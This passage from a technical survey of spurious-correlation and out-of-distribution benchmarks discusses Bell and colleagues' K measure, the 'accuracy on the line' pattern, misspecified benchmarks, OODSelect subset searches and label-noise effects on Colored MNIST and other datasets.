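| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Waterbirds, Citybirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST pass all three tests. ImageNetBG, in which models are trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures and tested on pictures with swapped backgrounds, fails all three. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the test of convergent validity.

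The paper sets no numerical thresholds for passing its criteria, and some margins are small. For example, Animals vs. Plants passes the discriminative power criterion with 2.96, while ImageNetBG fails with 2.16. Animals vs. Plants also passes the ERM failure criterion even though it has no usable shortcut, probably because its groups and classes are so unequal in size. Uneven accuracy across groups is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark tests reliance on a cue.

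The 0.65 for ImageNetBG is hard to reconcile with SubpopBench, where ERM averaged 88.4% and scored 81.0% on the worst of nine classes. Those scores imply a standard deviation of at least 2.6 points across classes. A value of 2.6 would still be the lowest in the table.

Discriminative power also depends on which methods exist at the time of the test. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that scores could cluster because every method is equally poor, but they think this is unlikely in practice when ERM is among the methods and fails on some group. The linear cow-camel problem of Aubin and colleagues is a counterexample, because all four methods did about equally badly on it. It would fail the requirement for discriminative power even though it has a clear cue and a perfect solution.

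### Does $K$ measure the effect of the cue?

Reweighting by group also corrects for rare classes, so $K$ can be high without a spurious correlation. CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with patients' race and gender as the attributes, has a $K$ of 1.35, slightly above that of Waterbirds. But *Change is Hard* reports mutual information below 0.001 between these attributes and the label. The dataset's main shift is class imbalance, with about 90% of the images in one class, so its $K$ is probably high because ERM neglects the rare class. This explanation is less likely for Waterbirds, because Animals vs. Plants has the same class imbalance but a low $K$, although its classes may be easier to tell apart.

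A low $K$ can mean that the cue causes no difficulty, but it can also mean that reweighting failed to remove the reliance on the cue. On MultiNLI, $K$ is −0.15 even though the cue does harm. GroupDRO scored 76.0% there in SubpopBench, against 66.8% for ERM and 68.8% for reweighting.

Bell and colleagues ran two robustness checks to address the concern about the choice of models. Replacing the reweighted copy with one trained by GroupDRO gave almost the same values of $K$ overall, with a correlation of 0.97. Changing the learning rate or batch size for both copies gave correlations above 0.9. Neither check varied the underlying network, which was always a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text.

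According to the paper, values of $K$ from these two networks are not comparable. This weakens the verdict on MultiNLI, because the study's only other text benchmark is CivilComments, a set of internet comments. MultiNLI's score rests either on a comparison with CivilComments alone or on comparisons with image benchmarks, which the paper rules out.

Computing $K$ also requires group labels, both to reweight the training data and to find the worst test group. Bell and colleagues list this as a limitation, and say that failing their test for a requirement is different from failing the requirement. They recommend weighing several kinds of evidence. They stress that they are criticising the use of MultiNLI as a test of spurious correlations, not the dataset, whose creators built it for another purpose. They also argue that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because its binary gender labels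 could harm people who do not fit them.

### What agreement between benchmarks can show

Each convergent-validity slope is fitted to at most nine points, and each point is itself an uncertain correlation. With the study's 22 methods, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.76.

Research on language-model agents shows how unstable such estimates can be. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the rank correlation between two safety benchmarks was −0.64 with seven models and +0.02 with 18. When one organisation's models were left out of the 18, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on which organisation was excluded. The paper adds that disagreement does not invalidate benchmarks that measure different behaviours.

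Two benchmarks can agree because they share a flaw, so agreement does not prove that they are valid. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results for 53 models on 56 language-model benchmarks. A shared score format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better (regression coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept, such as reasoning (0.138). Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

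Waterbirds and Citybirds use the same birds, pasting procedure and group sizes, so they would probably agree even if $K$ measured nothing useful. They also have the same $K$, which helps produce the steep slopes that give both benchmarks the highest validity scores. A new dataset with a similar $K$ but different images and group sizes would be a stronger test of $K$.

Another useful control is to measure how consistently a benchmark ranks models. *BenchBrowser* (2026) compares model rankings on a full test set and on a smaller part of it, then checks whether another benchmark's ranking differs by more than these two differ from each other. Some test items on the same topic still reversed the order of models. For Waterbirds and NICO++, this control would show how much of the disagreement comes from small test groups. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*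 examines how accuracy before the shift relates to accuracy after it, rather than comparing benchmarks with each other.

### Picking the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues turn $K$ into a recipe for someone with a new dataset:

1. Label the groups and train the ERM and reweighted copies.
2. Calculate $K$.
3. Find the valid benchmark with the closest $K$ for the same kind of network.
4. Use the method that did best on that benchmark.

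They tested the recipe by treating each dataset in turn as the new one. The table compares the recipe with using GroupDRO, the best method on average over all benchmarks, and with using ReSample, which draws rare groups more often and is the best on average over the valid benchmarks. Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from different regions of the world.

| New dataset | GroupDRO | ReSample | Closest benchmark's best method |
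|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 |
| Average | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 |

The paper counts the recipe as best on five of the eight datasets, but on one of these, NICO++, it tied with ReSample because it chose ReSample. It beat the next-best option on the other four by 0.1 to 1.1 points. On MetaShift, it scored 7.7 points below ReSample, so its average is lower than that of using ReSample everywhere. These results are better evidence for leaving invalid benchmarks out of an average than for choosing a method by the closest $K$.

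Bell and colleagues' new runs also changed which methods came first. Deep feature reweighting and CRT had led in the published scores with group labels. In the new runs, LISA was best on Waterbirds, and focal loss, which gives more weight to hard examples, was best on NICO++. A recipe that copies a benchmark's single best method could therefore recommend a different method after a rerun. Practitioners would be safer trying the top few methods on their own validation data, and anyone who can calculate $K$ already has the group labels to do so.

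Recent papers still rely on the same few datasets. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and Colored MNIST for its image experiments. On Colored MNIST, it includes only methods with a worst-group accuracy above 70%, so readers cannot check whether the full ranking there agrees with the rankings on the other datasets.

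## When ordinary accuracy and shifted accuracy rise together

Comparing benchmarks requires several that measure the same thing, but researchers can also check a single benchmark by testing many models on it and plotting each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On many popular benchmarks, the points lie close to a rising line, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. On Colored MNIST, by contrast, ERM beats IRM in the training environments but loses to it by almost 50 percentage points on the reversed colours.

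### From rebuilt test sets to a general pattern

In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested existing models on their rebuilt ImageNet test set. Accuracies were lower than on the original test set, but they rose almost linearly with the original accuracies. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern under many other shifts, using more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks.

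They rescaled both axes with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 98% to 99% accuracy covers as much of the axis as going from 50% to 61%. On these axes, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation in OOD accuracy for the rebuilt ImageNet test set, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data moved the model along the line but not off it.

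One exception was Camelyon17, a dataset of tumour images from several hospitals, where models with an ID accuracy of 95% had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%.

We would expect a model that relies on a spurious cue to gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy. The joint rise therefore seemed to show that such cues rarely matter in practice. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the problem of spurious correlations is dismissed in many benchmarks for this reason. Miller and colleagues were more careful, and left open whether raising ID accuracy is the best way to raise OOD accuracy.

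### The argument that the benchmarks are misspecified

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the rising lines are a product of the test data. The argument has four steps:

1. A spurious cue that predicts the label in training raises the ID accuracy of a model that uses it.
2. A benchmark tests robustness to that cue only if using the cue lowers OOD accuracy.
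3. On such a benchmark, models that gain ID accuracy from the cue lose OOD accuracy, so a strong rising line cannot hold.
4. A strong rising line is therefore a sign that the shift did not penalise the cue, and that the benchmark cannot show which methods avoid it.

The paper calls a benchmark of this kind misspecified and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on a cue. An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes such a condition in words, requiring that at test the cue's correlation with the label reverse or its signal become weak enough relative to its noise.

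A toy model shows how weak is weak enough. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let the core feature be $x \sim \mathcal{N}(y, 1)$, and let the cue be $z \sim \mathcal{N}(2y, 1)$ in training and $z \sim \mathcal{N}(my, s^2)$ at test. A model that predicts the sign of $x + wz$ has the test accuracy

$$A_{\text{OOD}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + wm}{\sqrt{1 + w^2 s^2}}\right).$$

When $w = 0$, the model ignores the cue and scores $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%. When $w > 0$, using the cue lowers test accuracy whenever $m \le 0$, but for positive $m$ it does so only if $s^2 > m^2 + 2m/w$.

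The best weight for the training distribution is $w = 2$, which gives an ID accuracy of 98.7%. The table compares this model with the one that ignores the cue. The cue's noise stays at $s = 1$.

| Cue at test | $m$ | Uses the cue | Ignores the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 | 98.7 | 84.1 |
| Half as strong | 1 | 91.0 | 84.1 |
| A quarter as strong | 0.5 | 81.4 | 84.1 |
| Uninformative | 0 | 67.3 | 84.1 |
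| Reversed | −2 | 9.0 | 84.1 |

Halving the cue lowers the first model's accuracy by almost 8 points, but that model still beats the second by 7 points. A drop in accuracy from ID to OOD data alone therefore does not show that a benchmark penalises the cue. Here the penalty begins only if $m$ falls below about 0.62, or if the cue keeps its full strength but the standard deviation of its noise rises from 1 to more than 2.45.

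Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to recognise a collapsed lung partly by the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. If a second hospital also takes most of its X-rays after treatment, the tube remains a good cue there, and models that use it will do well at both hospitals. Accuracy at the two hospitals would then rise together across models, but a model could still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

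### Which benchmarks pass

Colored MNIST passes when the reversed environment is the test set. Under the original recipe, OOD accuracy falls by 6.5 points for each point gained in ID accuracy, among models that recognise the digits perfectly but differ in how often they predict from shape when it conflicts with colour.

Whether a benchmark is well specified depends on the split as well as the images. When the reversed environment is part of the training data and the 0.8 environment is the test set, shape is the best feature to learn, and models that recognise digits better will have higher ordinary and shifted accuracy. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested a similar change by adding a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the worst environment remained far from the median when colour and label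 were correlated in the usual direction in the new environment, but was much closer when the correlation was reversed.

The misspecification paper audited datasets from the two standard suites, DomainBed and *WILDS*, and found that most show accuracy on the line. In later results for individual splits, shown in the next table, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is at least 0.80 for PACS tested on sketches, VLCS tested on LabelMe photographs, camera-trap images from a new location, and CivilComments. This may explain why no method clearly beat ERM in DomainBed, since ignoring a useful cue brings no benefit on such data. For new benchmarks, the misspecification paper suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

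A rising line is a warning only if the models in the plot differ in how much they use the cue. On Colored MNIST, a model that guesses has 50% ordinary and shifted accuracy, and a perfect shape model has 75% on both. A plot of only grey-image networks of varying quality would show a rising line between these points, even though the test set penalises colour heavily. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found falling patterns in several real datasets, and this seems to be partly because their models were diverse.

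A weak correlation also doesn't show that a dataset contains a spurious cue, because it can have other causes. Camelyon17's wide spread of OOD scores may reflect chance differences between training runs or staining methods. A dataset on which the two accuracies rise together can still be useful, for example for measuring how well models perform at new camera locations.

### Searching for subsets where the line falls

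A test set that lies on the line as a whole may still contain many examples on which a cue does harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, designed a method called OODSelect to find them. It works in three steps:

1. Train a varied collection of models on the same training data. The researchers used between 710 and 4,200 per dataset.
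2. Record which models classify each OOD example correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size $S$ on which ID and OOD accuracy have the lowest possible correlation.

Trying every subset is impossible, so each example $j$ gets a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and gradient descent minimises

$$\operatorname{corr}\bigl(A_{\text{ID}}, A_{\text{OOD}}(s)\bigr) + \lambda\Bigl(S - \sum_j s_j\Bigr)^2 .$$

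The accuracies are on the probit scale, and the second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The method needs no group labels.

For each dataset, the table lists the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues report with a correlation of −0.3 or below. The last column gives the rank correlation on that subset, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models.

| OOD test data | Correlation, full set | Subset size | Share of full set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
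|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps, location 46 | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

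Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not explain the results, but the two measures have opposite signs for PACS and hospital 5, so the reversal is doubtful in those two cases. The paper also gives a correlation of −0.60 for the X-ray subset in one place. The strong correlations for both Camelyon17 hospitals contrast with the scattered results of Miller and colleagues, who used different models.

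### Would any search find such subsets?

A hypothetical example shows why large subsets are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a weak model classifies 70 of 100 test images correctly and a strong one 80. Both are right on 60 images, only the weak model on 10, and only the strong model on 20. Removing 11 of those last 20 leaves 89 images, of which the weak model gets 70 right and the strong one 69. The weak model now leads on 89% of the test set, but only by one image, and the images need not contain any spurious cue.

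Salaudeen and colleagues made several checks:

- **New models:** They chose the subsets with one set of models and measured the correlations in the table with another. For the X-rays, the correlation stayed negative, though weaker, when the two sets came from different families of architecture.
- **Random subsets:** These nearly always kept a strong positive correlation.
- **The hardest examples:** Subsets of the most misclassified examples mostly had correlations near zero at small sizes, so the method does more than pick hard examples.
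- **Distant examples:** Choosing the images least like the training data, as measured by CLIP features, often gave positive correlations and never reproduced the strong negative ones.
- **Overlap:** Separate searches for subsets of different sizes chose many of the same examples.

The check with new models is the most informative because it shows that the reversal recurs in models trained on these data and is not an accident of particular training runs. Random subsets are a much easier test to pass, since a large random subset resembles the full set whatever caused the reversal.

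Wrong test labels are another possible cause, since a better model will more often disagree with a wrong label. The check on hard examples does not show whether they are the cause. If every model gets an example wrong, accuracy on it cannot vary between models, so the correlation is automatically zero for small subsets of the hardest examples. Larger subsets sometimes had negative correlations, as low as −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays.

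Salaudeen and colleagues also tested general vision-language models without training them on the benchmark, and the results are some evidence against wrong labels. On the selected subsets, the correlations between these models' ordinary and shifted accuracy were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. If most of the labels were wrong, the models with higher ordinary accuracy should have had lower shifted accuracy here too. They caution that the correlations do not show that such models are robust, partly because the models may already have seen the benchmark data. That possibility also weakens the evidence about the labels, since a model can memorise wrong ones.

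The method does not identify the cue. In the X-ray subset, the prevalence of one category of lung-lining condition was 68%, compared with 61% in the full set, which is a modest clue. For the photograph datasets, the researchers used a language model to generate descriptions such as frost and motion blur, but found this unreliable. Running the same search on fresh ID data would be a useful control. If it also found large subsets with falling lines there, the search itself would be a more likely explanation for them than the shift. Reporting the slope would also help, because a correlation of −0.9 can occur even when the models' accuracies differ by less than a percentage point.

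### Label noise can turn the line around

Wrong training labels can make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen when models memorise those labels using *nuisance features*, which are inputs irrelevant to the task.

The core feature cannot explain a wrong label, so a model that fits every training example has to use something else, such as an unusual patch of background. These extra weights do little harm on ID data. If the nuisance features shift at test, however, many small errors can add up. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses $k$ nuisance features with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, and that the test shift pushes against those weights by at least $\gamma$ on average. If the classifier's positive scores are at most $C$, with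 $C < k\tau\gamma$, the shift reverses a positive answer with probability at least

$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ measures the random variation in the shift. The bound approaches 1 as the number of nuisance features grows.

In a simulation with one core feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, more training data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. A larger dataset has more wrong labels to memorise, so the classifier used more nuisance features. With clean labels, more data improved both. The shift was unusually harsh because the researchers moved each nuisance feature in the direction that would most hurt the model they were testing. When they made the shift nearly independent of the model's weights, ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated again.

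Their Colored MNIST experiment used these settings:

- The labels follow the original recipe, except that the share of flipped labels varies between experiments.
- The two training environments have colour correlations of 0.35 and 0.7, and the test set has 0.1 and no label noise.
- The models are three-layer networks with widths from 16 to 2,048, trained for 1,000 steps with the aim of fitting every training label.

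ID and OOD accuracy rose together at the two lower noise levels and moved in opposite directions at the two higher ones. This is consistent with the original benchmark, where shape is the better predictor until label noise passes a threshold.

The description leaves the cue strengths unclear. If 0.35, 0.7 and 0.1 are the shares of images whose colour agrees with the label, colour is almost useless in the combined training data (52.5% agreement) and reversed at test. If they are the shares of images given a matching colour, with the rest coloured at random, the cue only weakens, from 0.675 and 0.85 in training to 0.55 at test. The paper's reference to a "smaller spurious correlation" at test fits the second reading better. Colour becomes the better predictor above 47.5% label noise under the first reading and above about 24% under the second, so it is hard to tell how much of the reversal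 comes from memorisation and how much from colour.

A second experiment separates the causes better. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region matched the object type 90% of the time.

| Training data | Fits every label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Region cue, clean labels | Yes | Positive |
| Region cue, noisy labels | Yes | Negative |
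| Region cue, noisy labels | No | Positive, but weaker |
| No region cue, noisy labels | Not stated | Almost none |

The line sloped downward only when the data had both the cue and the noise and the networks had memorised the labels. The noise level was 50%, far higher than in most datasets, so the experiment is better evidence that this can happen than that it usually does. The experiment also complicates the misspecification test, because the line's direction depended on the training labels and on when training stopped, even though the test images stayed the same. A judgement about a benchmark therefore applies to a particular combination of training data, test data and models.

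### What a scatter plot adds to a single score

On Colored MNIST, a model that guesses at random has an OOD accuracy of 50%, and so does a model that reads digits perfectly but follows shape in 62% of the cases where shape and colour conflict. Their ID accuracies are 50% and about 79%, so plotting ID against OOD accuracy distinguishes a model that has learned nothing from one that has learned the digits but still relies on colour.

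A plot can also show whether a method improves robustness or only general accuracy. If ordinary models form a rising line, a new method has to lie above it to show a benefit beyond what its ID accuracy predicts. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers under gradually changing conditions, found that larger models had higher OOD accuracy. But within one family of models, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358 after controlling for ID accuracy, so the larger models' advantage came from their higher ID accuracy. Boglioni and colleagues used the same kind of correction to compare text test sets.

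When shifted accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, choosing the model with the best ID validation score tends to pick one of the worst on shifted data. Teney and colleagues point out that researchers who select models this way will miss the best OOD models and be unable to see that they exist.

The builder of a synthetic benchmark can mark on the plot where a cue-only model, a perfect core-feature model and random guessing should fall, and add the measured position of the reference model. The ID scores should come from unseen images. The caption should state how many models are plotted and how they differ. It should also give the sign and slope of the line. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes $R^2$ as the usual measure of the pattern, but $R^2$ is the same for a rising line and an equally tight falling one.

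Each test environment needs its own plot, because averaging over environments can hide one where shifted accuracy falls as ordinary accuracy rises. DomainBed's averages hid ERM's failure on the reversed colours in the same way.
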